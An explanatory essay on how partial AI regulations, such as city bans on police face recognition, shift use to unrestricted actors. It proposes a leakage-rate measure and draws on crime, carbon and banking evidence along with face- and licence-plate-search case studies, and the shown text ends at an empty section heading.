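# How restricting some actors shifts dangerous AI capabilities to others

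## What displacement means and how to measure it

In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), displacement is the shift of some use of the technology from people bound by a rule to people who are not. Suppose a city forbids its police to run face searches, in which software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of named faces. A detective there emails a suspect's picture to an officer in the next town, which has no such rule, and the officer runs the search and sends back a name. The suspect has still been through a face search, but the city's police didn't operate the software.

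Many AI rules bind only some actors. Some apply to city police or federal agencies, and others to chip buyers in one country. A company that declines to sell a system it considers dangerous restricts only itself. How much such a restriction achieves depends partly on how the actors it doesn't cover respond.

### Rules that bind some actors and leave others free

A *partial restriction* is a rule that binds some of the actors able to do a thing but not others. Actors bound by the rule are *restricted actors*, and actors who could do the same thing but are not bound by the rule are *unrestricted actors*. A town that has no face-search software and cannot get any is therefore not an unrestricted actor, even if its laws would allow face searches.

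Often the gap comes from how drafters define who must obey. An *actor-based rule* applies to particular kinds of people or organizations ("no city department may run a face search"), while an *activity-based rule* applies to anyone who engages in the conduct ("no one may run a face search on a stranger without consent"). *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts AI interventions by the actor they target, from chip designers to end users. The city face-recognition bans it mentions are actor-based, since they cover government agencies. According to the paper, where newcomers can enter a market easily, a rule that binds only the established firms may just shift the activity to less scrupulous providers.

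An activity-based rule can still be partial. If a city banned everyone within its limits from running face searches, people in the next town could still run them. Bank regulators have argued over the two approaches for years. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, calls the debate "marred by imprecision". It concludes, contrary to a common view, that even well-designed activity-based measures do not necessarily give competitors a level playing field. It also explains that regulators often target firms because a bank becomes dangerous through a combination of activities, which a rule on any single activity misses. For example, a bank might borrow heavily and also fund long loans with deposits that can be withdrawn at once.

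*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on the most advanced AI systems apply to developers above some level of annual research spending, instead of to models above some level of training computation. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below that threshold. A spending rule would cover such a model whatever its size, but it would deliberately leave developers who spend less unrestricted. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, where a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If Curl and Rozenshtein are right about easy entry,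 that cost keeps the activity from moving to developers outside the rule, and the protection lasts only as long as the cost stays high.

### Three ways for a use to move

People use "displacement" for three different events, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing about the others.

An unrestricted actor may work on behalf of the restricted one. In the case of the detective's email, the same investigator still gets the same name, but someone else runs the search. Because the restricted actor initiates the search, a rule can address this by forbidding the request.

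An unrestricted actor may take up the activity without being asked. For example, if the city's police give up face searches, a shopkeepers' association worried about theft might start running them on its members' cameras. If an AI company withdraws a product on safety grounds, a rival might sell something similar to the same customers. Banning requests to other actors would not prevent these cases, because no one made a request. The actors may not even know that a restriction influenced their choice. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, describes an example in energy markets. When countries with climate policies burn less fuel, the world price drops, and countries without such policies may burn more.

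Lastly, the restricted actor may find another source, which is called *substitution*. This happens when a rule works by cutting off supply, as when a government forbids its chipmakers to sell to buyers in a particular country. The rule legally binds only the sellers, but it also restricts the buyers, who may buy from another country or learn to make the chips themselves. Substitution can outlast the rule, since a new factory can keep operating after the ban ends.

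Criminologists disagree about whether displacement includes a new offender taking over from the original one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* limits the term to changes offenders make so they can keep offending, such as switching to another street, time or method. The Center calls it replacement when a new offender takes the place of one the police have arrested. In *Anticipated Consequences*, a study for the evaluation of British burglary projects, Hamilton-Smith counts this as "perpetrator displacement", because some opportunities pay so well that a removed offender soon has a successor. The wider definition suits AI rules better, because people whom a city wants to protect from face searches gain little if a shopkeeper runs the searches instead of a detective.

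### Displacement, disobedience and arbitrage

Whether an act is lawful displacement depends on how the rule is worded, so the same act can be lawful displacement in one city and a violation in another. If an ordinance bans police only from "using" face-search software, the detective's email may well be legal. If it also bans them from requesting or acting on results from somebody else's software, the email is a violation. Lawyers call a provision that forbids reaching the banned result indirectly an *anti-circumvention clause*.

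*Diversion* is the covert movement of controlled goods to a barred recipient, in breach of the rule. A trader might order chips for a permitted buyer, then ship them to a barred one under false papers. Diversion runs through a third party, as lawful displacement does, but better enforcement of the existing rule can reduce diversion, while it can't prevent acts the rule allows.

*Regulatory arbitrage* is a looser term. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) defines it as structuring activity to exploit gaps or differences in the law, with examples ranging from tax shelters to companies that move across borders. All or nearly all lawful displacement would fit that definition. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement on the term's scope and thinks the broadest readings encourage fatalism about regulation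 in general. A narrow sense is more useful here, in which the restricted actor moves to a laxer regime and continues its activity there, as an AI company does when it relocates abroad. Displacement differs in that the restricted actor stays where it is, and the activity shifts to other actors or draws on another supplier. Governments can respond to arbitrage by aligning their laws, though Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects rivalry between them to hinder this and leave them choosing between the risk of arbitrage and the risk of fragmented rules.

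A restricted actor can also stay where it is and continue the activity under a different legal description. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, and look for opportunities for it in the European Union's AI Act. They count conduct as avoision if it obeys the letter of the law, defeats the law's purpose and profits the firm. A firm might add a human reviewer to an automated system and argue that the result no longer meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The incentives they describe also apply to displacement. By estimates they cite, compliance adds as much as 17% to development costs, while fines for violations reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so firms have reason to look for a legal way to escape the duties rather than defy them. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little behaviour under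 the Act has been documented yet, and they argue mostly from precedents in other fields.

### The leakage rate

The measure comes from climate economics. Governments that tax or cap carbon emissions at home worry that producers elsewhere will emit more. The IPCC defines *carbon leakage* as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries. *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation* (Ritz, 2009) applies the ratio to a single industry in which a carbon price covers some firms but not their competitors. Those firms are much like two police forces, or two AI companies, under different rules.

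For AI the thing to count is uses: searches run, say, or computing power obtained. If a rule removes R uses from restricted actors, and D uses reappear through unrestricted actors because of the rule, the *leakage rate* is

L = D / R

At L = 0 nothing reappears, and at L = 1 everything does. L can exceed 1 if the outside route is so cheap or convenient that people use it more than they used the old one. One climate model in the IPCC's review gave values from 25% to 130%, depending on its assumptions. L can also be negative. For example, a neighbouring police chief might take the city's ban as a warning and cut back too, an effect that criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

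Diversion and disobedience change different terms in the sum. When a chip is smuggled, a use that had stopped reappears, which adds to D. When a detective ignores the ban and runs the search at a city terminal, the use never stopped, so R is smaller.

Counting uses settles the matter only if every use does equal harm. Let h_r be the average harm of a use that the rule removes and h_u the average harm of a use that reappears outside. The rule takes away harm of h_r × R and brings back h_u × D. Total harm falls only if the second quantity is smaller than the first, and dividing both by h_u × R gives the condition

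L < h_r / h_u

Suppose a city's police would have run 100 face searches in a year, but a ban stops all of them. If 30 of those searches happen in the next town instead, L = 0.3. We count the harm of one search in the city as one unit.

| Harm of one outside search | Harm removed | Harm brought back | Change in total harm | Harm falls only if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (equally harmful) | 100 | 30 | falls 70% | 1 |
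| 2 units | 100 | 60 | falls 40% | 0.5 |
| 4 units | 100 | 120 | rises 20% | 0.25 |

The leakage rate is 0.3 in every row, but the harm of an outside search varies. An outside search might do more harm for ordinary reasons, such as poorer record-keeping. A city force may log each search, so that a supervisor can audit it and a defence lawyer can ask how the police got a name. If the search is done in another town as a favour and nobody logs it, a false match is much harder to discover. At this leakage rate, the ban does net harm once an outside search is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a city one.

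If the neighbouring force has better software and stricter review, its searches may instead do less harm than the city's did. If they did half the harm, total harm would fall by 85%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls displacement "benign" when the crime that reappears does less harm than the original problem and "malign" when the move makes matters worse. Its example of benign displacement, with 100 fewer crimes in the target area and 50 more in the area next to it, has a leakage rate of 0.5.

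Ritz similarly splits carbon leakage into how dirty outside production is compared with inside production and how much output moves. He adds a term for the possibility that restricted firms continue part of the activity in a cleaner form. Suppose a city runs 250 searches a year, each causing one unit of harm, and starts requiring a judge's warrant for each one. The number drops to 150, and the warrant makes each remaining search 20% less harmful. The requirement removes 100 units of harm from the searches that stop and 30 from those that continue. If 30 searches move to the next town and cause four units of harm each, they add 120 units, so total harm falls by 10. In the table's last row, the same leakage made total harm rise. A rule that also makes the remaining activity less harmful can therefore reduce total harm at a higher level of leakage than a rule that only prohibits activity.

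All of this arithmetic has two limits. It uses averages, but the searches that move are unlikely to be a random sample, since a detective will probably make the effort to ask a neighbour only in serious cases. It also leaves out benefits, such as correctly identifying a murderer through a face search, so the threshold shows only whether harm falls, not whether a partial rule is worth having.

### Why the rate is hard to observe

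Neither number in the fraction is easy to get. Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to ask early on whether anyone can observe compliance, and point out that it is far easier to see whether a chip shipment crossed a border than whether a company follows its own safety practices. Displacement is harder still to measure, because it depends on what people do who don't have to report to the regulator.

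D is hard to count because a search that one officer runs as a favour for another may be recorded under the wrong force's name, or not at all. Chesa Boudin, formerly San Francisco's district attorney, told reporters that "Police are using it but not saying they are using it", according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*. The known figures are therefore minimums. For example, PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024) repeats the *Washington Post*'s finding of "at least 13" outside searches for police in Austin, Texas. The figures also don't include a count of the searches that the ban prevented, so nobody can turn them into a rate.

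R compares the number of searches run under the ban with the number that would have been run without it. Suppose the city ran 40 searches in the year before its ban, while police everywhere were adopting the software, and would have run 100 in the year after. The ban then removed 100 searches. An analyst who used the old figure of 40 would divide 30 by 40 and report a leakage rate of 0.75 instead of 0.3. Sometimes even the earlier figure is unavailable. Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Wisconsin asked Milwaukee's police about their face searches and learned, after five months and a threat to sue, that the department does not track such requests in individual investigations. A search of the city's email for "facial recognition" found 196,688 messages from 2020 to 2025,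 but that is not a count of face searches.

Missing records make outside use more harmful and also hide it. Suppose each of the 30 outside searches does four units of harm, but only 10 leave a trace. An analyst will see 40 units of harm return against the 100 the ban removed, and conclude that harm fell by 60% when it actually rose by 20%. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that AI regulation often fails this way, by pushing risk into "less visible domains where monitoring is weaker". The mechanism is plausible, but the paper's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it cannot show how often this happens.

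The neighbouring town might have run more searches even without the city's ban, so D should include only the extra searches that the ban caused. Hamilton-Smith met the same problem with burglary. Offenders can change their area, their method or their type of crime, so an evaluator does not know where to look, and looking everywhere hides any effect in the normal variation of the crime figures. Hamilton-Smith's solution was to predict where displaced burglars would most probably go and measure there. An evaluator of a face-search ban could do the same by picking the few neighbouring forces that own the software and already share cases with the city, then comparing the change in their searches with the change at similar forces too far away to be useful to the city's detectives.

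Harm per use is the hardest of these quantities to measure. Ritz can measure a steel mill's emissions in tonnes, but there is no such unit for a face search. But the threshold needs only the ratio of outside to inside harm, so a rough bound on each may be enough. If outside searches are at most twice as harmful as the city's own, strong evidence that L is below 0.5 shows that the ban reduced harm. If they might be four times as harmful, the same evidence doesn't settle whether it did.

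## What crime prevention, climate policy and banking have measured

Criminologists, climate economists and banking economists have long tried to measure how much of an activity moves when a measure covers only part of it. They have reported figures of 26% for crime, 27% for carbon emissions and 60% for mortgage lending. Only the carbon figure is a leakage rate, and it comes from models of the economy.

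### Crime in the next street

Suppose a council fits better locks and lighting on a housing estate to prevent burglary. To detect displacement, evaluators count burglaries before and after on the estate and in a *buffer zone*, the surrounding streets where the estate's burglars would most probably go. They also count burglaries in a similar but distant control area to estimate the general trend. In the invented figures below, burglary in the control area falls by 10%, so it would probably have fallen by 10% in the other two areas without the council's changes.

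| Area | Before | After | Expected without the locks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate | 200 | 120 | 180 | 60 fewer |
| Buffer zone | 100 | 110 | 90 | 20 more |
| Control area | 400 | 360 | 360 | none |

The locks removed 60 burglaries and 20 reappeared nearby, a leakage rate of 0.33. An evaluator with no control area would see a fall of 80 where the locks were fitted and a rise of 10 nearby, and would report a rate of 0.125.

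Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, turned this comparison into a standard measure, the weighted displacement quotient. If A, B and C are the counts in the treated area, the buffer zone and the control area, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after, then

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The quotient for the figures in the table is −0.33. Its sign has the opposite meaning to the leakage rate's, so a negative quotient means displacement and a positive one means crime also fell in the buffer zone. Bowers and Johnson attribute displacement to a measure only if crime fell in the treated area, since otherwise there was nothing to displace.

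A fall in crime in the buffer zone is a *diffusion of benefits*, and it makes the leakage rate negative. This may happen because burglars don't know how far the new locks extend, or because they decide the whole neighbourhood is no longer worth the trouble.

Diffusion of benefits happens about as often as displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. Those evaluations contained more than 570 checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. Among checks for effects on other places, diffusion was more common, at 37% against 23% for displacement.

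The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, so it doesn't measure how much crime moved. Guerette and Bowers had only 13 studies with enough data to compare the crime that moved with the crime prevented. In those studies, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented, which implies a leakage rate below 1.

The underlying evidence is also uneven. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, reviewers recorded any result that looked "consistent with" displacement, although many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to show whether it had occurred and a few gave no supporting data. Nearly half of the checks looked for crime moving to other places. Only 31 looked for crime moving to other times, but these found displacement most often, in 36% of cases. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette 2009), a guide for police,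 adds that some displacement is undetectable because offenders may move to a jurisdiction that supplies no data or switch to crimes that are harder to spot, such as internet fraud.

The review by Guerette and Bowers left out targeted policing, but David Weisburd and colleagues studied it in Jersey City, New Jersey. Police there cracked down on street markets for drugs and prostitution, and the researchers monitored two buffer zones. Guerette reports that they found signs of diffusion in both. In interviews that helped explain this, offenders said they were reluctant to work elsewhere, partly because other offenders controlled the alternative spots.

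In a later trial in Bogotá, Colombia, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019, *Place Based Interventions at Scale*) tested more intensive policing and city services. They found modest, imprecise effects on the treated streets, and crime, especially property crime, moved nearby. They could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%. There was weaker evidence that homicide and rape fell by 5% across the city, and they suggest that a visible state presence may deter crimes of passion more easily than crimes of calculation. If they are right, the reassuring average in the older research may be a poor guide to AI, since a detective who wants a face search or a company that wants computing power is acting deliberately.

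### Carbon across the border

An *emissions trading system* caps the total emissions of the firms it covers and requires them to hold a tradable permit for each tonne they emit. Firms outside the system do not pay for permits. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of such systems and separates those that use models to predict leakage from those that test for it after a system has started.

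Carbon leakage rates in 25 comparable modelling studies ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Part of that spread comes from the choice of model. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower models, which often cover a single sector, although earlier reviews found the opposite. The mean is therefore as much a summary of modellers' assumptions as a forecast.

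The observed data look quite different. Chen and colleagues pooled the results by the route that emissions might take:

| Route | Studies pooled | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Transfers between plants of one firm | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
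| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

These averages measure effects on trade, power generation, emissions or investment, not leakage rates, so readers can't compare their sizes across rows. The important result is whether each interval includes zero, and only the investment interval clearly excludes it.

The trade studies found little leakage in goods, but most of them cover years when the European Union (EU) gave vulnerable industries generous free permits. Those industries barely paid the carbon price, so they had little reason to lose business to foreign rivals. These studies therefore can't show how much leakage there would be without the free permits.

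The evidence from investment is harder to dismiss. China's pilot carbon-pricing systems charged an average of only about $5 per tonne, yet within three years researchers could detect firms investing in places the systems didn't cover. A steel company is unlikely to move an existing mill because of a new carbon price, but it can build its next one elsewhere. Trade figures might barely change for years while this happens.

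The electricity result shows how counting uses differs from counting harm. Power companies covered by a regional emissions cap in the north-eastern United States imported more electricity, mainly from gas-fired plants in neighbouring states. Emissions rose in those states (leakage), but total emissions could still fall when the imports replaced coal power, because gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal.

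The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge meant to limit leakage, has applied to imports since January 2026. Importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods must buy certificates for the emissions from making them. The certificate price follows the EU permit price, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose a tonne of steel causes two tonnes of emissions and a permit costs €80 per tonne of emissions. An EU mill that buys all its permits pays €160 per tonne of steel, which a foreign mill with no carbon price does not pay. The charge adds €160 to the imported steel, so a European buyer can no longer avoid that cost by switching to a foreign mill. The EU is withdrawing the free permits as the charge phases in.

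Chen and colleagues report that border charges of this sort lower the leakage rate by about 8 percentage points in models. Much of the leakage remains because the charge affects only competition between producers. It doesn't reduce leakage through cheaper fuel on the world market or help a European mill selling outside the EU. Even so, the same principle could apply to AI, through conditions on results obtained where a rule doesn't apply.

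Coverage made a larger difference. The modelled leakage rate fell by almost five percentage points for every additional ten percentage points of world emissions that a system covered.

### Mortgages outside the banks

*Shadow banks* lend money without taking deposits, so they escape many of the rules that bind ordinary banks. Their share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and online, or "fintech", lenders grew especially fast. During those years regulators tightened the rules on banks, but online lending also improved. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two causes in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*.

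For regulation, they used four new burdens on banks that weighed more heavily in some places than in others:

- higher capital requirements, which make a bank fund more of its lending with shareholders' money;
- stricter treatment of mortgage servicing rights, the right to collect a borrower's payments for a fee;
- lawsuits over earlier mortgages;
- a change of supervisor for some lenders after the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision.

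They then compared how lending changed in heavily and lightly affected places, a method called difference-in-differences. Better software was available nationwide, so it should have raised online lending in both groups, and the comparison largely removes its effect. Banks lent less where the new burdens were heavier, and shadow banks "partially filled these gaps", as Buchak and colleagues put it.

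Comparing fintech lenders with other shadow banks, which face similar rules but rely less on software, helps isolate the effect of technology. The fintech lenders charged interest rates 0.14–0.16 percentage points higher and seemed to use different information to set them. Borrowers were apparently willing to pay extra for a more convenient service, which regulation alone would not explain.

Finally, they built a model of the mortgage market, which attributes roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. These estimates depend on the model. An earlier version of the work put the shares at up to 55% and 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*.

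An estimate like the 60% figure makes it possible to calculate D, the displaced use in the leakage rate. If shadow banks make 100 more loans than before, and 60 of those are due to regulation, D is 60. If the rules lead banks to make 80 fewer loans, the leakage rate is 60/80, or 0.75. If banks make 200 fewer loans, it is 60/200, or 0.3.

Chicago Booth notes that fintech lenders, which are shadow banks, rely almost entirely on mortgage-market support from two government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These companies are a *chokepoint*, an input or intermediary that most routes to an activity must pass through and few actors control. In a later paper, once titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, Buchak and colleagues found that disruptions in the market where lenders sell their loans affect lending far more than changes in banks' capital requirements do. A government that wanted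 to limit the shift to shadow banks could therefore have acted on the buyers of the loans instead of supervising every small lender.

### What makes an activity move

The effort and risk of switching explain much of the variation. A casual shoplifter whose local shop improves its security is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket, as Guerette points out, and a drug dealer who changes corners may meet a violent competitor. A borrower turned away by a bank only has to fill in another application. People weigh the effort and risk against how much they want the result, so Guerette expects career criminals and people with addictions to move more readily than opportunists. The burden of the rule itself may matter less than one would expect. The carbon price explained almost none of the variation between models in the review by Chen and colleagues, and Chinese firms redirected investment at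 a carbon price of $5 a tonne.

Displacement also requires an alternative location or supplier, and the capacity of the alternatives matters more than their number. Paroussos and colleagues, in a modelling study that Chen and colleagues cite, found that leakage through competition between producers would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's climate effort. Many countries would still be outside the agreement, but none could replace as much of Europe's heavy industry as China could. After police closed a marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, people claimed that it had moved. Guerette reports that the supposed new location was a smaller market selling heroin, and that none of the old dealers had turned up there.

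How much an activity can move depends on how long it has to do so. Electricity crosses a state line immediately if the wires exist, while heavy industry moves one new factory at a time. Most crime evaluations look only at the short term and at nearby streets. That works for burglary, because burglars tend to stay in areas they know, but it would work less well for AI, because distance hardly matters when sending a file.

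These results don't give a leakage rate for AI, but they suggest that the rate would be high for software, which resembles mortgage lending. Once another organization has a working system, it can run one more search at very little cost, and the person asking may need only a contact there. The main check is the supplier, if it hosts the software itself and can refuse or cancel accounts.

Data are just as mobile, and copies stay in use after a rule restricts the original holder. The number of alternative sources varies much more, though. Many companies may sell records of where phones have been, but a state's driving-licence photographs come from a single agency. A rule on that agency could cause little leakage, at least for new photographs, because old copies gradually go out of date.

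Advanced chips look more like steel. They are expensive physical goods, few companies can make them, and a buyer who loses access can't quickly build a factory. This suggests that the leakage rate will be low at first and rise later as investment responds. Unlike steel, however, a chip can be used from another country, because its owner can keep it in a data centre and rent out its computing power over a network.

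## Face and licence-plate searches run by another police force

Austin, Texas, banned its police from using face recognition in June 2020. Police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north, had an account with Clearview AI, a company whose software compares a photograph with billions of images copied from social media and other websites. Austin officers began emailing photographs to Leander. MacMillan (2024), who obtained the emails for the *Washington Post*, found that one Leander officer ran most of the searches and had become known within the Austin force; one detective wrote, "I was referred to you by our Robbery Unit".

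A police force banned from using face recognition loses its software and its database of faces, but its detectives need only a photograph to ask a neighbouring force for a search. Clearview, the software's supplier, has tried to limit this by forbidding customers to share their access with other agencies, and in 2023 it told them it would restrict the export of results. The Leander officer seems to have kept sending results by pasting the images into emails.

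### How the bans treat a result from outside

The Markup examined 17 facial recognition bans in early 2021 for *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*. In six of the cities, officials said police could still use facial recognition results from outside sources. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, would accept a match from another police agency but not from a business, while a police spokesman in Madison, Wisconsin, said officers could use matches from businesses.

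Pittsburgh's ban exempts "databases, programs, and technology regulated, operated, maintained, and published by another government entity". Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for it under protest, called it "simply for window dressing" because the police could still search through the state. Before the vote, TribLive's *Pittsburgh councilman to introduce bill that restricts facial recognition use* reported that the city's police owned no face-recognition software but could use the technology through the Pennsylvania Justice Network, a statewide police system. If so, the exemption preserved their only access to it. Such a ban removes few or no searches, so there is little to displace and the leakage rate is close to zero divided by zero. The ordinance mainly limits what the city can do in future. According to PublicSource, the city needs the council's approval before it acquires or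 uses the technology, except in an emergency.

Northampton, Massachusetts, has no such exemption, but its police chief told The Markup that officers could use matches from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) disagreed, because the city's law forbids spending any resources on face recognition, including staff time. On Marlow's reading, an officer who spends ten minutes following up an emailed match has broken the law. The chief presumably treats the match as a tip like any other, since somebody else did the face recognition.

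Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020. The city's *Prohibit the acquisition and use of Face Recognition Technologies by City bureaus* forbids city staff to knowingly request, use or keep information that comes from face recognition, or to direct anyone outside the city government to run a search for them. If a match arrives by accident, staff must stop using it as soon as they learn where it came from, and report the incident to a public council hearing within 60 days. These reports should create a record of outside searches that would otherwise leave none. But staff can't report a search they don't know about, such as when an officer elsewhere sends a name without explaining how they got it.

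A second measure, the City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, covers private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater. Portland's police therefore shouldn't be able to get a match from a local shop either, unless one of the measure's exceptions applies. Neither measure binds the county, the state or federal agencies. The drafters therefore told city staff to work with the county, the transit agency and the schools so that residents would not develop "a false sense of security".

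A strictly worded ban doesn't by itself stop the searches. Austin's ban also covers "information obtained" from face recognition, so the Leander emails probably broke it, unless an exception for imminent danger applied. The police department said nobody had authorized them.

### A match nobody admits requesting

In 2019 San Francisco became the first city to ban face-matching software. The next year its police sent out a bulletin with a photograph of someone suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC) ran a face search and replied with a name. The city's ban does not cover NCRIC, which is a *fusion centre*, one of about 80 American offices where federal, state and local agencies pool information. Its director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that it runs a face search whenever it gets an identification request. "The worst thing I can do is hold onto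 a potential match", he said. The San Francisco police said they had not asked for a face search, and that several officers had already recognized the suspect.

A bulletin like this falls between a request and an unprompted offer. The sender asks only whether anyone knows the face, but may well expect a recipient to run it through software. Chesa Boudin, the former district attorney, told MacMillan that San Francisco's police commonly relied on this, and that it gave them plausible deniability. A police spokesman called the claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Nobody can tell from the bulletins who is right, because one sent in the hope of a face search looks the same as any other. A ban on requesting searches would be hard to apply here, but a ban on using the results would apply whatever the sender intended.

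### Eighteen known searches and no leakage rate

MacMillan found that Austin's police had received the results of at least 13 face searches from Leander. Officers had explicitly asked for at least six, between May 2022 and January 2024, and it wasn't clear whether anyone had asked for the other seven. Some of the searches appear to have produced hits. One officer replied "That's him! Thank you very much" to a set of photographs, and the man in them was later charged with aggravated assault. San Francisco's police made at least five requests, to a fusion centre and to the police in neighbouring Daly City, and none produced a match. The department accepted that these requests violated the ban, but it faced no consequences from the city.

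The difference between 13 and five is little evidence of which ban is bypassed more often. San Francisco's figure comes from the police department's own report to the county's board of supervisors. Austin's comes from public records requests and confidential sources, who could have revealed searches that a department wouldn't report or didn't know about.

These counts are minimums for D, the number of displaced searches. There appears to be no public figure for how many face searches either force ran before its ban, so R, the number of searches each ban removed, is a guess, and the leakage rate depends heavily on it. If Austin's police would have run one search a week from June 2020 to January 2024, the ban removed about 190 searches, and 13 outside searches give a leakage rate of about 0.07. If an outside search does twice as much harm as one by Austin's own police, the ban still reduces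 harm as long as there were fewer than 95 outside searches, about seven times the known number. But if Austin's police had no face-search software and weren't going to get any, the ban removed almost nothing, and the Leander searches might have happened without it.

The outside searches may be more harmful. Clearview's chief executive warned customers that sharing results with people untrained in face recognition could lead to more mistakes. The Austin detectives who received the photographs may have had no such training, since their own force wasn't supposed to use the technology.

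### Three ways into a licence-plate network

With licence-plate readers, the restricted force owns the data and outsiders want to search it. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, sells roadside cameras that photograph each passing car and record its plate, the time and the place. Police can search these records to find where a car has been, and can let other agencies do the same.

Washington State's Keep Washington Working law restricts the use of local police resources for civil immigration enforcement. It doesn't bind federal agents or police in Texas, who may be able to search the licence-plate cameras that local police use. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, examines these outside searches. The center asked 48 police agencies for their search logs and sharing settings, and got records from 35 jurisdictions.

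| Route | How it works | Washington agencies affected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sharing ("front door") | The agency adds US Border Patrol to the list of organizations that can search its cameras | At least 8 |
| Network settings ("back door") | Border Patrol can search the cameras although the agency never explicitly approved it | At least 10 |
| Searches on another's behalf ("side door") | An officer who has access runs the search for a federal agency | 1 agency ran searches marked "ICE"; police elsewhere ran immigration searches on the cameras of 19 |

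Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the federal agency that carries out deportations. The one local case was in Yakima County, where someone at the sheriff's office ran two searches across 89 camera networks and gave "ICE" as the reason. Five other forces ran searches for federal investigators who mainly handle other crimes but had been helping with immigration cases. The researchers also cite a local blog's report that federal agents emailed police mailing lists in June 2025 to ask for Flock searches, and that officers from several forces ran them. As in Austin, one agency had another run its searches, but these were for number plates instead of faces.

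The Kittitas County sheriff and the police in Mount Vernon and Olympia showed no sign of back-door or side-door searches. The researchers suggest this was because all three shared only with agencies inside the state. Their table makes that less certain, because Renton and Prosser also listed no organizations outside the state, yet Border Patrol searched their cameras. Kittitas did list some, and its log covered only one month. An agency's list of approved organizations therefore did not reliably show who could search its cameras.

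Flock disputes the report. In its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), the company wrote that customers have complete control over sharing, and that it never shares their data without their knowledge or permission. It also told FOX 13 Seattle that there is no "back door" (*UW report states federal immigration agencies accessing WA police cams*). The disagreement is partly about whether the Washington forces had ticked a box in their settings that lets agencies across the country search their cameras. The records did not show whether they had. If they had, they gave permission, perhaps without realizing that it included Border Patrol.

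Flock's account is hard to accept in full, though. In August 2025 it acknowledged a federal pilot programme it had not disclosed, and said it had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". A year later, after a review of searches in Redwood City, California, the company took "full accountability" for unintended sharing there, according to The Almanac. Flock said its earlier logs were too limited to show the cause in some cases.

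Flock also said that it had removed federal agencies from statewide and national searches, and had added filters that block searches for prohibited reasons such as immigration. Search logs from Spokane County suggest that both changes miss many searches. RANGE's *'Alien.' 'Ice pick-up.' 'immigration violation.'* (2025) counted searches of the county's cameras in roughly the first half of 2025. Border Patrol ran 186, and an account belonging to Homeland Security Investigations, another federal agency, ran 182. At least 45 out-of-state agencies, mostly local police, ran more than 1,000 immigration-related searches, which removing the federal accounts would not have stopped. A filter would catch the searches marked "ICE", but almost 70,000 others were logged with only "investigation" as the reason and no case number.

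The county's own deputies ran at least 167 searches for federal agencies such as the Drug Enforcement Administration. Sheriff John Nowels said that helping with criminal investigations is appropriate and does not violate state law. He may be right about the law, but only one of those searches had a case number, so nobody can use the log to check whether the rest were for criminal cases.

### The San Francisco audit

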